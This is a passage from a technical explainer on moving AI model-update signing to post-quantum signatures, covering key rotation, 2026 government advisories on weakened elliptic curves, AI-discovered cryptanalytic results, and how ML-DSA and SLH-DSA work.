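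If the public key is fixed in a chip, the car will accept forged updates for seven years, from 2034 to 2041, as will every other car with the same key. The carmaker can replace the chip in each car or switch off updates, but switching them off would leave any flaws in the model unrepaired. The exposure would last eleven years if the attack came in 2030 and three if it came in 2038.

If the car's software can change the key, the carmaker can avoid this. In 2029, for example, it could send an update, signed with the old key, that installs code for checking ML-DSA signatures and a new public key, then deletes the old key. Cars that install it before 2034 are safe from the attack. A car that spends 2028 to 2035 in a garage without a connection still trusts the P-256 key when it comes back online, and an attacker's update may reach it before the carmaker's does. If the 2029 update adds the new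 key without deleting the old one, every car remains exposed for the full seven years.

The carmaker's most important decision is therefore which hardware to choose before the car is sold. Hurst advises buyers to ask vendors to show how they would change the algorithm that a device uses to verify its firmware. If the change requires replacing the circuit board, the buyer can still choose another product. Many chips already in use are inflexible. Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, notes that most TPMs (security chips that store keys) more than a couple of years old support only RSA-2048 and P-256.

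### The warning of December 2026

On 2 December 2026 the NSA told the owners, operators and suppliers of US national security systems to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. In a press release quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), the agency gave a new reason besides quantum computers. AI companies had told the government of discoveries that "impact the security of some cryptographic systems currently in use".

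The agency did not name the systems. In a joint statement the same day, the NSA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) said that the advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle then issued a statement supporting a faster transition.

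On 3 December, NIST (2026) said it had assessed the research Anthropic reported and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. It urged organisations to "aggressively accelerate" their plans, starting with critical systems. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, observes that this assurance seems to refer to lattice results Anthropic had published on 30 November, not to the secret discoveries.

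The NSA's technical advisory gave the best clues to those discoveries. In it, the agency told operators to list the algorithms they use and look especially for older ones it does not approve. Its examples included EdDSA (a family of elliptic-curve signatures) and every elliptic curve except P-384 and P-521, so P-256 is unapproved too. For new root keys, the agency accepted P-384 or 3,072-bit RSA, or 2,048-bit RSA where old equipment needs it.

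Valsorda (2026), who maintains the Go programming language's cryptography libraries, concluded in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* that 256-bit elliptic curves are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". Valsorda noticed that the advisory's examples covered the common 256-bit curves but not RSA. Valsorda also inferred that the attack runs on ordinary computers, because a new quantum algorithm would be a serious threat only alongside a big advance in quantum hardware, and the NSA mentioned none.

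Hurst found the same list inconclusive. The NSA's earlier guidance had already specified P-384 and RSA with at least 3,072 bits, so the advisory might have recommended them even if nobody had discovered an attack.

This explanation does not easily account for Garrett's finding that the NSA tolerates 2,048-bit RSA in old equipment but makes no such exception for P-256. NIST's tables rate P-256 as stronger than 2,048-bit RSA and level with 3,072-bit RSA, at 128 bits, which means that the best known attack takes about 2¹²⁸ steps. The NSA may have made the exception because some old equipment can use nothing better than 2,048-bit RSA, while it may not know of any that supports P-256 but not P-384. Another possible reason is that P-256 may now be weaker than 2,048-bit RSA.

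Garrett leaned towards the second explanation because of browser makers' actions. Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) announced that Chrome would stop trusting certification authorities that use P-256 keys from 15 March 2027. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, also announced a move away from P-256. Chrome will still trust authorities with 2,048-bit RSA keys, which suggests that Google considers P-256 weaker. It will also still accept P-256 keys belonging to individual websites, so Garrett guesses that an attack takes substantial resources. Breaking an authority's key lets an attacker impersonate any site instead of just one.

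Hurst wrote before Google's announcement, and old guidance alone does not easily explain the browser makers' haste. A company that signs models should think of its key as more like a certificate authority's than a website's, because a single forged signature could reach every customer.

### What has come out since

On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI identified themselves as the companies behind the discoveries. They said in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The flaws lie in the underlying mathematics, so a software patch cannot remove them. The companies said that NIST's post-quantum standards rely on different mathematics and are unaffected, and that they would move their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027. They did not name the weakened algorithms, and Constantin (2026),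 in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*, reports that they will not publish their methods.

Press reports on 8 December supported Valsorda's reading. Slashdot's *Anthropic, OpenAI Found Flaw In Weaker Version of Elliptic Curve Cryptography* (2026) relays a New York Times report that the weakness affects a version of elliptic-curve cryptography and can be exploited without a quantum computer. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Identified, OpenAI Reproduced Elliptic-Curve Weakness* (2026), Anthropic found it in October and OpenAI reproduced much of the result in November.

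How much an attack would cost is still unknown. int08h's *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (2026) pointed out on 4 December that no public paper explained the weakness. The security writer Bruce Schneier reported hearing from a reliable source that P-256 was broken, but cautioned that cryptographers use the word differently from most people. They may call a scheme broken when an attack is faster than it should be, even if nobody could afford to run it. Matthew Prince, the head of Cloudflare, which the government had briefed, advised people to assume RSA is affected too. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thought people were reading too much into the advisories.

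The news removes model publishers' main reason for waiting, which was that forging signatures was expected to require a large quantum computer. If an ordinary computer can break P-256 at some price, day A may already have arrived for attackers with enough money, and the car in the example could be exposed for all fifteen years. Valsorda recommends moving to ML-DSA, or to P-384 or 3,072-bit RSA where ML-DSA is not yet possible. P-384 and RSA are only a stopgap because Shor's algorithm breaks them too.

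### Deadlines

Most official deadlines predate the December warning. An executive order of 22 June 2026 moved the deadline for the US federal government's transition from 2035 to 2030, and *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Vought, 2026) set out how agencies should make the transition. NIST's final plan, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026), published in October, separates signatures from key establishment, the step in which two computers agree on an encryption key. EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026) gives the federal targets as 2030 for key establishment and 2031 for signatures. Stevens adds that these targets apply to high-value assets.

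For other uses, NIST will deprecate RSA and elliptic curves after 2030 and disallow them after 2035. Organisations may still use a deprecated algorithm at their own risk, but not a disallowed one. The final plan applies these dates to every key length, whereas the 2024 draft would have deprecated only weaker keys, such as 2,048-bit RSA, in 2030 and left P-256 unrestricted until 2035.

The NSA has its own list of approved algorithms, called CNSA 2.0. According to Wiley Connect's *Migrating from Traditional Algorithms to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, all new purchases for national security systems must comply from 2027, and the systems as a whole must comply by 2035.

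| Date | Change | Who must act |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | New purchases must use quantum-resistant algorithms | US national security systems and their suppliers |
| 15 March 2027 | Chrome stops trusting certification authorities with P-256 keys | Certification authorities and the websites they serve |
| First half of 2027 | Anthropic and OpenAI move their own systems | The two companies |
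| 2029 | Google's target for its own transition | Google |
| End of 2030 | RSA and elliptic curves no longer allowed on their own in high-risk uses | Organisations following the EU's roadmap |
| After 2030 | NIST deprecates RSA and elliptic curves | US federal agencies |
| 1 January 2031 | Most important migration work finished | UK organisations with high-value data, critical systems or complex dependencies |
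| 31 December 2031 | Post-quantum signatures on high-value assets | US federal agencies |
| After 2035 | NIST disallows RSA and elliptic curves | US federal agencies |

These dates may move earlier. Soghoian reports that NIST is reviewing whether the older algorithms are still adequate and will soon publish a faster timetable.

None of these rules directly binds a private company that sells a model to other private companies. Stevens expects such companies to face NIST's dates through customers' purchasing requirements, product certification and auditors. Even on the current timetable, the car in the example would still rely on P-256 six years after NIST disallows it for federal use.

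Official advice specific to AI goes back to May 2025, when *AI Data Security*, published by the NSA, CISA and partner agencies, recommended quantum-resistant signatures for the datasets used in training and fine-tuning. The same reasoning applies to finished weights, which also pass between many parties before use.

Deadlines do not guarantee that the work gets done. Hurst recalls that the US government ordered its agencies to sign their internet domain records by December 2009, and that NIST can still find unsigned federal domains almost seventeen years later. But Soghoian fears that a rushed migration will take important systems down. If a carmaker deletes the old key before the code for checking the new signatures works properly, its cars will reject every later update, including any that would fix the mistake.

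## How does ML-DSA (Dilithium) work, and how safe is it?

In ML-DSA, the public key gives a system of equations with errors, and the private key consists of the small secret numbers that satisfy it. Nobody knows a practical way to recover these numbers from the public key, even with a quantum computer. A signature shows that the signer knows them without revealing them.

### Lattices and equations with errors

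A lattice is the set of all points reached by adding whole-number multiples of a few starting vectors. The starting vectors may be long even when the lattice contains short ones. For example, (13, 9) and (18, 13) generate a lattice that contains the shorter vector 5 · (18, 13) − 7 · (13, 9) = (−1, 2). Finding the shortest vector is easy in two dimensions, but the time the best known methods take grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Attacking ML-DSA's private key means finding a short vector in about 2,000 dimensions or more.

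The equations with errors can be rewritten as a lattice problem. A small example shows why the errors make them hard to solve. The equations 3x + 5y = 4 and 7x + 2y = 3 modulo 17, where only the remainder after dividing by 17 counts, have the solution x = 2 and y = 3, which school algebra finds easily. If an error of 1 is added to the first right-hand side and −1 to the second, they become 5 and 2, and the same method gives the wrong answer, x = 0 and y = 1. To eliminate x, the solver multiplies one equation by 7 and the other by 3, which multiplies the errors too. With hundreds of unknowns, the errors soon grow too large for this method to recover the answer.

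Cryptographers call this problem learning with errors (LWE). In the version that Bai, Jangir and colleagues (2025), in *A quasi-polynomial time quantum algorithm for the extrapolated dihedral coset problem*, use, the secret s is a list of n numbers modulo q. The attacker receives m pairs

(aᵢ, ⟨aᵢ, s⟩ + eᵢ),

where aᵢ is a list of n known numbers, ⟨aᵢ, s⟩ means multiplying matching entries and adding the results, and eᵢ is a random error. The task is to find s.

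ML-DSA saves space by using polynomials with 256 coefficients in place of single numbers. The coefficients are remainders modulo q = 8,380,417, and X²⁵⁶ counts as −1, so a product never has more than 256 coefficients. If the polynomials had only two coefficients, X² would count as −1, and (1 + 2X)(3 + X) = 3 + 7X + 2X² would become 1 + 7X. Multiplying by a 4 × 4 matrix of these polynomials, which contains 4,096 numbers, is equivalent to multiplying by a 1,024 × 1,024 matrix of single numbers, which would contain more than a million.

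Lattices built from such polynomials are called module lattices. Their degree is the number of coefficients in each polynomial, always 256 in ML-DSA, and their rank is, roughly, the number of polynomials in each vector. ML-DSA relies on two problems about them:

- **Module-LWE.** Given a random matrix A and t = As₁ + s₂, where s₁ and s₂ have small coefficients, find s₁ and s₂. This protects the private key.
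- **Module-SIS** (short integer solution). Given a random matrix A, find a vector x with small coefficients, not all zero, such that Ax = 0. This protects against forgery.

The vectors (x, y, w) for which Ax + y = wt form a lattice, because adding two of them gives another. The lattice contains an unusually short vector, (s₁, s₂, 1), and anyone who could find it would have the private key.

### Making and checking a signature

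To generate keys, the signer chooses a random matrix A and two vectors s₁ and s₂ with small coefficients, then calculates t = As₁ + s₂. The public key is A and t, and the private key is s₁ and s₂. To sign a message M, such as the manifest of a model update, the signer proceeds as follows:

1. Choose a random vector y with moderately large coefficients.
2. Calculate w = Ay and round each coefficient to get w₁. This is the commitment.
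3. Calculate c = H(M, w₁), where the hash function H outputs a polynomial whose coefficients are mostly 0 and otherwise 1 or −1. This is the challenge.
4. Calculate the response z = y + cs₁.
5. If a coefficient of z is too large, or w − cs₂ is too close to a rounding boundary, return to step 1. Otherwise the signature is (c, z).

The verifier knows A, t, M, c and z, and calculates

Az − ct = A(y + cs₁) − c(As₁ + s₂) = Ay − cs₂ = w − cs₂.

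Since cs₂ is small, this rounds to the same w₁ that the signer used. The verifier hashes M with the rounded result, then checks that the output equals c and that the coefficients of z are within the limit.

Because c is a hash of the commitment, a forger has to fix the commitment before learning c. A forger who knew c first could pick any small z and calculate the matching commitment as Az − ct. The scheme comes from an identification protocol in which a verifier sends a random challenge after receiving the commitment. The hash function replaces the verifier, so the signer can work alone.

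The limit on the size of z's coefficients is just as important, because without it a forger could choose w₁, calculate c, and solve Az = w₁ + ct for z with linear algebra. A solution found this way would almost always have coefficients too large to pass the limit. Finding a small solution is close to the Module-SIS problem, and the security proof uses a variant, SelfTargetMSIS, that includes the hash function in the equation.

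### An example with small numbers

A simplified version of the scheme uses single numbers instead of polynomials and works modulo 1,000, so only the last three digits count. Rounding is to the nearest hundred. The secrets and the challenge are between −2 and 2, and y is between −20 and 20.

Let A = 327, s₁ = 2 and s₂ = −1. Then t = 327 · 2 − 1 = 653.

Suppose the signer draws y = 11 to sign a message. Then w = 327 · 11 = 3,597, which reduces to 597 and rounds to 600. If hashing the message with 600 gives c = 2, the response is z = 11 + 2 · 2 = 15.

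The verifier calculates 327 · 15 = 4,905 and 2 · 653 = 1,306, which leave remainders of 905 and 306 when divided by 1,000. The difference, 599, rounds to 600, so the hash gives 2 again and the signature passes.

A forger without the private key can use the same commitment and solve 327z = 600 + 306 to get z = 278. This value satisfies the equation but is far above the limit. These numbers are too small to be secure, since an attacker could try all five values of s₁ or every permitted z. In the smallest version of ML-DSA, s₁ alone contains 1,024 secret coefficients, and there are about 2¹⁹² possible challenges.

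### Why the signer sometimes starts again

In the example, the signer must discard any z above 16 or below −16. Suppose the signer draws y = 19, gets c = 2 and publishes z = 23 anyway. An attacker knows that y is at most 20, so 2s₁ must be at least 3. The only permitted value that fits is s₁ = 2, so a single signature has revealed the secret.

A response z between −16 and 16 reveals nothing about s₁. The product cs₁ is always between −4 and 4, so for every possible secret, exactly one y in the permitted range gives this z. Since the signer draws all values of y with equal probability, every possible secret is equally likely to produce this z.

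The signer must also check the rounding. If y = 13, then w is 251, which rounds to 300. With c = −2, the response z = 9 is well within the limit, but the verifier calculates 249, which rounds to 200. The hash would not match, so the signer has to discard this attempt too. In ML-DSA, the rounding check also stops signatures from leaking information about s₂.

The real limits follow the same pattern. In ML-DSA-44, the smallest version, the coefficients of y go up to about 131,000, and those of cs₁ are at most 78. Each of the 1,024 coefficients of z is therefore very likely to pass, but all of them pass in only about 54% of attempts. The rounding check passes in about 43%. Both checks pass in about 23.5%, so the signer needs 4.25 attempts on average. Signing time therefore varies, whereas the verifier calculates everything once.

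The signer must never use the same y for two different challenges. If it did, an attacker could subtract the responses to get z − z′ = (c − c′)s₁ and calculate s₁. ML-DSA derives y by hashing secret data from the private key together with the message and, by default, fresh random bits, so even a faulty random number generator should not cause a repeat.

### Sizes and security levels

FIPS 204 compresses the keys and signatures. The public key contains a 32-byte seed, from which anyone can regenerate A, and the upper 10 of the 23 bits of each coefficient of t. The verifier lacks the lower bits, so the signer adds a hint showing where those bits would change the rounding. An ML-DSA-44 signature takes 2,420 bytes, with 32 for the challenge, 2,304 for z and 84 for the hint.

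The standard defines three parameter sets, which take their names from the dimensions of A:

| | ML-DSA-44 | ML-DSA-65 | ML-DSA-87 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rows × columns of A | 4 × 4 | 6 × 5 | 8 × 7 |
| Range of secret coefficients | −2 to 2 | −4 to 4 | −2 to 2 |
| Nonzero coefficients in c | 39 | 49 | 60 |
| Public key | 1,312 bytes | 1,952 bytes | 2,592 bytes |
| Private key | 2,560 bytes | 4,032 bytes | 4,896 bytes |
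| Signature | 2,420 bytes | 3,309 bytes | 4,627 bytes |
| Average signing attempts | 4.25 | 5.1 | 3.85 |
| Security category | 2 | 3 | 5 |

A P-256 signature, by comparison, takes 64 bytes. The security categories describe how hard a scheme should be to break. Breaking a category 2 scheme should be at least as hard as finding two inputs with the same SHA-256 digest. For category 3, it should be at least as hard as guessing a 192-bit key for AES, the standard encryption algorithm, and for category 5, a 256-bit key. ML-DSA-65 is in category 3, although at least one paper on federated learning lists it in a different category.

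The best practical attacks treat a module lattice as if it had no special structure. They use lattice reduction, which repeatedly finds the shortest vector in a smaller block of dimensions and uses it to shorten the starting vectors. Dilithium's designers estimated that recovering an ML-DSA-44 key requires blocks of 423 dimensions. Finding the shortest vector in one such block takes about 2¹²³ steps on an ordinary computer or 2¹¹² on a quantum computer, not counting memory and several other overheads.

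### Anthropic's quantum algorithm

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that exploits the structure these attacks do not use. *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) reports that the company found the algorithm with unreleased Claude models and sent drafts to independent cryptographers and the US government on 16 November. Several of the cryptographers belonged to the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of 21 cryptographers from universities and industry.

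CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) gives the running time, leaving out less important factors, as

n^(p(r) · log n),

where n is the degree, r is the rank and p(r) is some polynomial in the rank. For a fixed rank, this is quasi-polynomial. It grows faster than any fixed power of n, such as n³, but much more slowly than an exponential such as 2ⁿ.

With p(r) set to 1 and logarithms taken to base 2, the formula gives 2⁶⁴ for n = 256 and 2⁸¹ for n = 512. Doubling the degree thus raises the exponent by about a quarter, whereas under previously known attacks it roughly doubles the exponent. The new algorithm is therefore bound to be faster at large enough degrees.

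The attack is not faster at degree 256. CIRG, which used AI models to optimise the attack and estimate how many operations it needs, found that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, a 302-digit number, would be far too few to break ML-DSA-44. If the simplified formula gives 2⁶⁴, the parts it leaves out must multiply the exponent by well over 15. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, makes the same point about the other lattice standards, whose degrees are at most 1,024, and notes that Anthropic's own paper calls the attack impractical for ML-DSA.

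Moving to a stronger version of ML-DSA also makes the new attack harder. ML-DSA-87 has the same degree as ML-DSA-44 but a higher rank, and the rank appears in the exponent of the attack's running time. This dependence led the computer scientist Scott Aaronson to soften his description of the result. Before the paper appeared, he wrote in *Now It Can Be Told* (Aaronson, 2026) that Module-LWE could no longer be considered hard for quantum computers. In an update quoted in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (Tsai, 2026), he says the effect on real systems may depend strongly on whether anyone can reduce the computation that higher ranks require.

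Anthropic said that its "long-term confidence" in ML-DSA and the related encryption standard ML-KEM had fallen. The reason is that designers had chosen key sizes assuming that the polynomial structure gives an attacker little help, but the algorithm shows that it helps a quantum attacker a great deal once the degree is large enough. Nobody has proved that degree 256 is safe from a better version of the algorithm. Anthropic still ranks the two standards among the strongest public-key algorithms available, Otto reports.

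According to a BBC report relayed by Tsai, Anthropic says the method could not be extended into a practical threat. CIRG, however, expects improvements in the near future and leaves open whether they will make the standards easier to attack. CIRG's caution seems better founded, because cryptographers outside Anthropic had studied the method for only two weeks, and one group's failure to improve an algorithm is weak evidence that nobody else can.

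A fast quantum algorithm for a related problem may not break LWE. Bai and colleagues had already found a quasi-polynomial algorithm for the extrapolated dihedral coset problem, to which LWE can be converted, but the conversion produces too few samples for the algorithm to break standard LWE. Anthropic also found no better quantum attack on lattices without polynomial structure, and CIRG says that other results in the same release strengthen the theoretical case for these lattices.

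### New attacks on ordinary computers

CIRG distinguishes Anthropic's algorithm from recent attacks that follow from another AI result and need no quantum computer. *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that on 26 October OpenAI published a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, along with a version for the proof checker Lean. The hypothesis concerns the standard puzzle of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three variables. It says that the worst-case solving time must grow exponentially with the number of variables.

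If such puzzles have a faster solution, so do other problems that can be written in a similar form. CIRG does not name the lattice attacks that use this idea, but Smart (2026), in *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors*, fits the description. ChatGPT wrote the document, dated 21 November, with prompting from the cryptographer Nigel Smart. It encodes an LWE problem with polynomial structure as a network of true-or-false variables. The running time is

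2^O(N / √log N),

where N is the number of polynomial equations, times the degree, times the number of bits kept from each coefficient. The letter O means that the formula ignores a constant factor.

The time is subexponential because the exponent grows more slowly than N, but the saving is tiny. With logarithms to base 2, the divisor √log N is about 3.2 for N = 1,280 and reaches 10 only when N is 2¹⁰⁰. The ignored constant could easily cancel this saving. The main derivation also assumes that the secrets are made of zeros and ones and the modulus is a power of two, but ML-DSA meets neither condition. Later parts extend the derivation to other cases under further assumptions. Smart does not claim a practical attack and says the underlying solver becomes useful only at astronomical sizes.

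Lattices without polynomial structure have a similar theoretical weakness. *A Provable Subexponential-Time Algorithm for LWE from n+o(n) Samples* (Hu, 2026) proves that, for certain sizes of error and modulus, an ordinary computer can distinguish LWE samples from random numbers in time 2^Θ(n / ln ln n). The divisor ln ln n grows very slowly, from about 1.9 at n = 1,024 to 2.6 at n = 1,000,000. The proof does not directly cover Module-LWE, because it requires independent equations and polynomial multiplication produces related ones.

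### The attack on HAWK

AI had already weakened another lattice signature in July 2026. HAWK was a candidate in NIST's search for additional post-quantum signatures and had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview, working mostly on its own, found a better attack in about 60 hours at a cost of roughly $100,000. Recovering a key for HAWK-256, the smallest version, was expected to take 2⁶⁴ steps, but the new attack needs 2³⁸, about 67 million times fewer. According to Matthew Green's blog Cryptography Engineering, HAWK's designers offered this weakened version as a challenge, not for real use. Larger keys remained impractical to break.

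HAWK's public key is a disguised description of a very simple lattice, and the private key undoes the disguise. Recovering the private key is an instance of the lattice isomorphism problem. Earlier researchers had proved that certain symmetries of the lattice would help an attacker, but had not shown whether anyone could find them. Claude found one, and the resulting attack roughly halves the exponent, though it still takes exponential time. HAWK would have needed keys twice as long, which would have removed its main advantage, its small size. *From HAWK Withdrawal to 7-Round AES* (2026) reports that the designers withdrew it.

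The attack on HAWK does not carry over to ML-DSA. An ML-DSA public key hides small secret values by adding errors to random equations. An attacker trying to recover those values has no disguised lattice to undo, so the symmetry used against HAWK does not help. Anthropic says the attack is specific to HAWK.

The doubt about expert review also applies to ML-DSA. Green points out that the attack combined known tools more thoroughly than people had and required no new mathematics. The mathematical problems behind ML-DSA have received far more attention than those behind HAWK, but Green argues that too few people have studied any of the hard problems in public-key cryptography to rule out better attacks.

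AI can also find faults in how a scheme uses a lattice problem, even if the problem itself remains hard. *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis* (Olejnik and Naskrecki, 2026) describes failures in eight published constructions, most of them based on lattices. In one electronic voting scheme, for example, a coerced voter could no longer hide how they had voted. ML-DSA was not among the eight. Every failure was in the construction rather than the underlying hard problem, so the hardness of Module-LWE alone does not make a scheme safe.

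Claims of a break can be wrong. *A New Paper Claims to Break ML-KEM, Falcon, Hawk, and NTRU* describes a May 2026 paper in which two experts found fatal errors. The paper's attack on ML-KEM tried to find an object that was the same for every secret key, so finding it could not reveal the key.

### How far to trust lattices

Daniel J. Bernstein argued for caution in *Understanding lattice risks*, a June 2026 post on the cr.yp.to blog. He is a cryptographer who helped design SPHINCS+ and a lattice encryption scheme that competed with ML-KEM's predecessor. Most of the post's examples concern encryption, but ML-DSA uses the same kind of lattice.

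Bernstein's strongest evidence is the history of ideal lattices, which are module lattices of rank 1. Craig Gentry used them in 2009 for a system that calculates with encrypted data. A quantum computer could break that system in polynomial time when it is built with the usual type of polynomials, which ML-DSA also uses. The designers of ML-KEM moved to higher ranks in response to advances of this kind. Bernstein asked whether such attacks would remain limited to rank 1. Five months later, Anthropic's algorithm worked against higher ranks for very large degrees, though not for the sizes in use.

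Attacks on lattices have also improved steadily. A 2010 paper estimated that breaking a lattice system of dimension 256 would take about 2¹⁵⁰ operations, and Bernstein says the true figure is far lower. Two papers in late 2025 each claimed to remove a few more bits of security. In February 2026, another claimed to remove a few bits from ML-KEM's security by using the module structure. Bernstein quotes a defender of the standard who wrote in June that no such attack was known.

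The proof that defenders often cite for Module-LWE does not cover ML-DSA's actual parameters. It shows that anyone who can solve random instances can also solve the hardest instances of a related lattice problem, but according to the cr.yp.to blog, it applies only to much larger systems. Even for LWE without polynomial structure, the best complete proof needs a dimension well above 10,000, while the largest dimension of s₁ in ML-DSA is 7 × 256 = 1,792.

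Years of public study have produced no attack that comes close to breaking ML-DSA-44. An attack that starts at 2¹²³ steps remains far out of reach even after saving a few bits. CIRG reports that Anthropic found no better attack for ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system. RSA and elliptic curves are not safer alternatives, because a quantum computer could break them with far fewer operations than the new algorithm needs against ML-DSA.

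Aaronson would have preferred to use lattices without polynomial structure from the start, despite their larger keys, because attackers might exploit that structure. Bernstein doesn't consider the security of even unstructured lattices settled, and recommends combining a lattice scheme with an older one. Neither argument supports continuing to use RSA or P-256 alone.

Software bugs may be a more immediate danger than new mathematical attacks. Bernstein recalls that the reference program for ML-KEM needed three rounds of emergency patches because its running time leaked information about secrets, and he has also published a paper on bugs in ML-DSA software. A signer that skips the size check on z would produce signatures that usually look normal but gradually leak the private key. A verifier that skips it would accept forgeries that anyone could compute. An operator can fix such a bug with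 a software update, unless the bug is in the code that checks the update.

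## How do SPHINCS+ and other hash-based signatures work?

Hash-based signatures avoid the doubts about lattices because their security depends on hash functions rather than on equations being hard to solve. The signer draws secret random values, publishes hashes of them, and signs a message by revealing some of the values. SLH-DSA, which NIST derived from SPHINCS+, builds on simpler schemes whose keys can safely sign only once or a few times.

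### A key that signs once

The computer scientist Leslie Lamport devised the simplest hash-based scheme in the 1970s. To prepare for signing one 256-bit digest, the signer generates 512 random 32-byte values, two for each bit, and publishes the hash of each value. To sign, the signer reveals one value for each bit of the digest, the first of the pair if the bit is 0 and the second if it is 1. The verifier hashes the 256 revealed values and compares the results with the published hashes.

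A forger who wants to turn a 0 into a 1 needs the other value of that pair. Only its hash is public, so the forger would have to find an input that produces that hash.

Each key can safely sign only one message. Two digests usually differ in about half of their bits, so two signatures reveal both values in about 128 pairs. A forger can then sign any message whose digest matches at the remaining 128 positions. Finding such a message takes about 2¹²⁸ attempts. A third signature leaves about 64 positions to match, and a fourth leaves about 32. Matching 32 takes around four billion attempts, which an ordinary computer can make in minutes.

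Lamport's scheme is also bulky. The signature takes 8,192 bytes and the public key 16,384.

### Winternitz chains and the checksum

A method named after Robert Winternitz shortens the signature by signing a whole hexadecimal digit, from 0 to 15, with one value. The signer starts from a secret x₀ and applies a hash function F repeatedly:

x₁ = F(x₀), x₂ = F(x₁), and so on up to x₁₅ = F(x₁₄).

The end of the chain, x₁₅, is public. To sign the digit 5, the signer reveals x₅. The verifier applies F ten more times and checks that the result is x₁₅.

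With this chain alone, anyone could change the 5 into a 9 by applying F four times to x₅ to get x₉. The signer therefore also uses a second chain, y₀ to y₁₅, to sign a checksum equal to 15 minus the digit. For the digit 5 the checksum is 10, so the signature is x₅ and y₁₀.

An attacker who wants to sign 9 can still calculate x₉. But the checksum for 9 is 6, so the attacker would also have to get from y₁₀ back to y₆, which means undoing F four times. Lowering the digit to 3 doesn't work either. The new checksum, 12, is easy to reach from y₁₀, but the attacker would have to get from x₅ back to x₃. Any change to the digit requires moving backwards on one of the two chains.

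For longer messages, the signer computes the checksum by adding up 15 minus each digit. SLH-DSA-128s, the version with the smallest signatures, uses 16-byte values, or 32 hexadecimal digits. Their checksum is at most 32 × 15 = 480, which takes three more digits. With one chain per digit, the signature needs 35 chains and 35 × 16 = 560 bytes, while Lamport's scheme would need 2,048 bytes for a message of the same length. The signer hashes the ends of all 35 chains together, so the public key takes 16 bytes.

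### Many keys under one root

A Winternitz key can also sign only once, so a publisher needs a new key for every release and a way to get all the public keys to the verifier. A Merkle tree, which Dahme used for sound recordings, replaces them with a single public key. The signer prepares many one-time keys and builds the tree from their public keys, and the verifier stores only the tree's root.

Take a tree with eight one-time public keys, K₀ to K₇, and suppose the signer uses K₂. The signature contains the Winternitz signature and three hashes, called the authentication path. The verifier proceeds as follows:

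1. Finish the Winternitz chains to calculate K₂.
2. Hash K₂ with K₃, the first item in the path.
3. Hash the hash of K₀ and K₁, the second item, with the result of step 2.
4. Hash the result with the third item, which covers K₄ to K₇, and compare the outcome with the stored root.

Doubling the number of keys adds only one hash to the path but doubles the signer's work, because the root depends on every key in the tree. A tree with 2⁶³ keys would take about 160,000 years to build at a billion hashes per second.

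### How SPHINCS+ combines the trees

SLH-DSA gets around this by stacking small trees in layers. SLH-DSA-128s has seven layers, and each tree has height 9, giving it 2⁹ = 512 one-time keys. The top layer is a single tree whose root is part of the public key. Each of that tree's 512 keys signs the root of one tree in the second layer, each key in those trees signs a root in the third, and so on. The bottom layer has 2⁶³ one-time keys in total.

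The signer derives every secret value by hashing one secret seed together with the value's position, so it can rebuild any tree when needed and never builds the whole structure. One signature requires only the seven trees between the top and the chosen bottom key. Rebuilding a tree gives the same root each time, so the one-time key that signs it from the layer above always signs the same value, and using that key again reveals nothing new.

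The bottom keys do not sign messages directly. Each one signs the public key of a FORS key (short for "forest of random subsets"), and the FORS key signs the message. In SLH-DSA-128s, a FORS key consists of 14 trees with 2¹² = 4,096 secret values each. To sign a message such as a manifest, the signer does the following:

1. Derive a random-looking value R from a secret, the message and, by default, fresh random bits.
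2. Hash R together with the message.
3. Use 63 bits of the result to choose one of the 2⁶³ FORS keys.
4. Split another 168 bits into 14 numbers of 12 bits. Each number selects one secret value from one of the 14 trees.
5. Reveal the 14 selected values with their authentication paths, then add the signatures from all seven layers.

The signer keeps no record of which FORS keys it has used, so two messages may share one, which FORS is designed to tolerate. After one signature, the chance that another digest selects only revealed values is 2⁻¹⁶⁸. After two signatures with the same FORS key, it is at most 2⁻¹⁵⁴, and after four, at most 2⁻¹⁴⁰. NIST's *Stateless Hash-Based Digital Signature Standard* (2024) sets a limit of 2⁶⁴ signatures per key pair, which would take over 58 years to reach at 10 billion signatures a second. A publisher who signs a million updates has about a 1 in 18 million chance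 of using the same FORS key twice.

### Where the 7,856 bytes come from

An SLH-DSA-128s signature consists of 491 values of 16 bytes each. The table also gives the estimated number of hash calls a verifier makes, based on eight calls per Winternitz chain, which is slightly above the average.

| Part of the signature | Bytes | Hash calls to verify |
|---|---|---|
| Random value R | 16 | 1 |
| FORS: 14 secret values, each with a path of 12 hashes | 14 × 13 × 16 = 2,912 | 14 × 13 + 1 = 183 |
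| Winternitz signatures: 7 layers of 35 chains | 7 × 35 × 16 = 3,920 | 7 × (35 × 8 + 1) = 1,967 |
| Paths through the 7 trees, 9 hashes each | 7 × 9 × 16 = 1,008 | 63 |
| Total | 7,856 | 2,214 |

*Smaller SLH-DSA*, a NIST presentation (Dang, 2025), gives the same total of 2,214 hash calls. In the first row, hashing the message counts as one call, although hashing a long manifest takes more.

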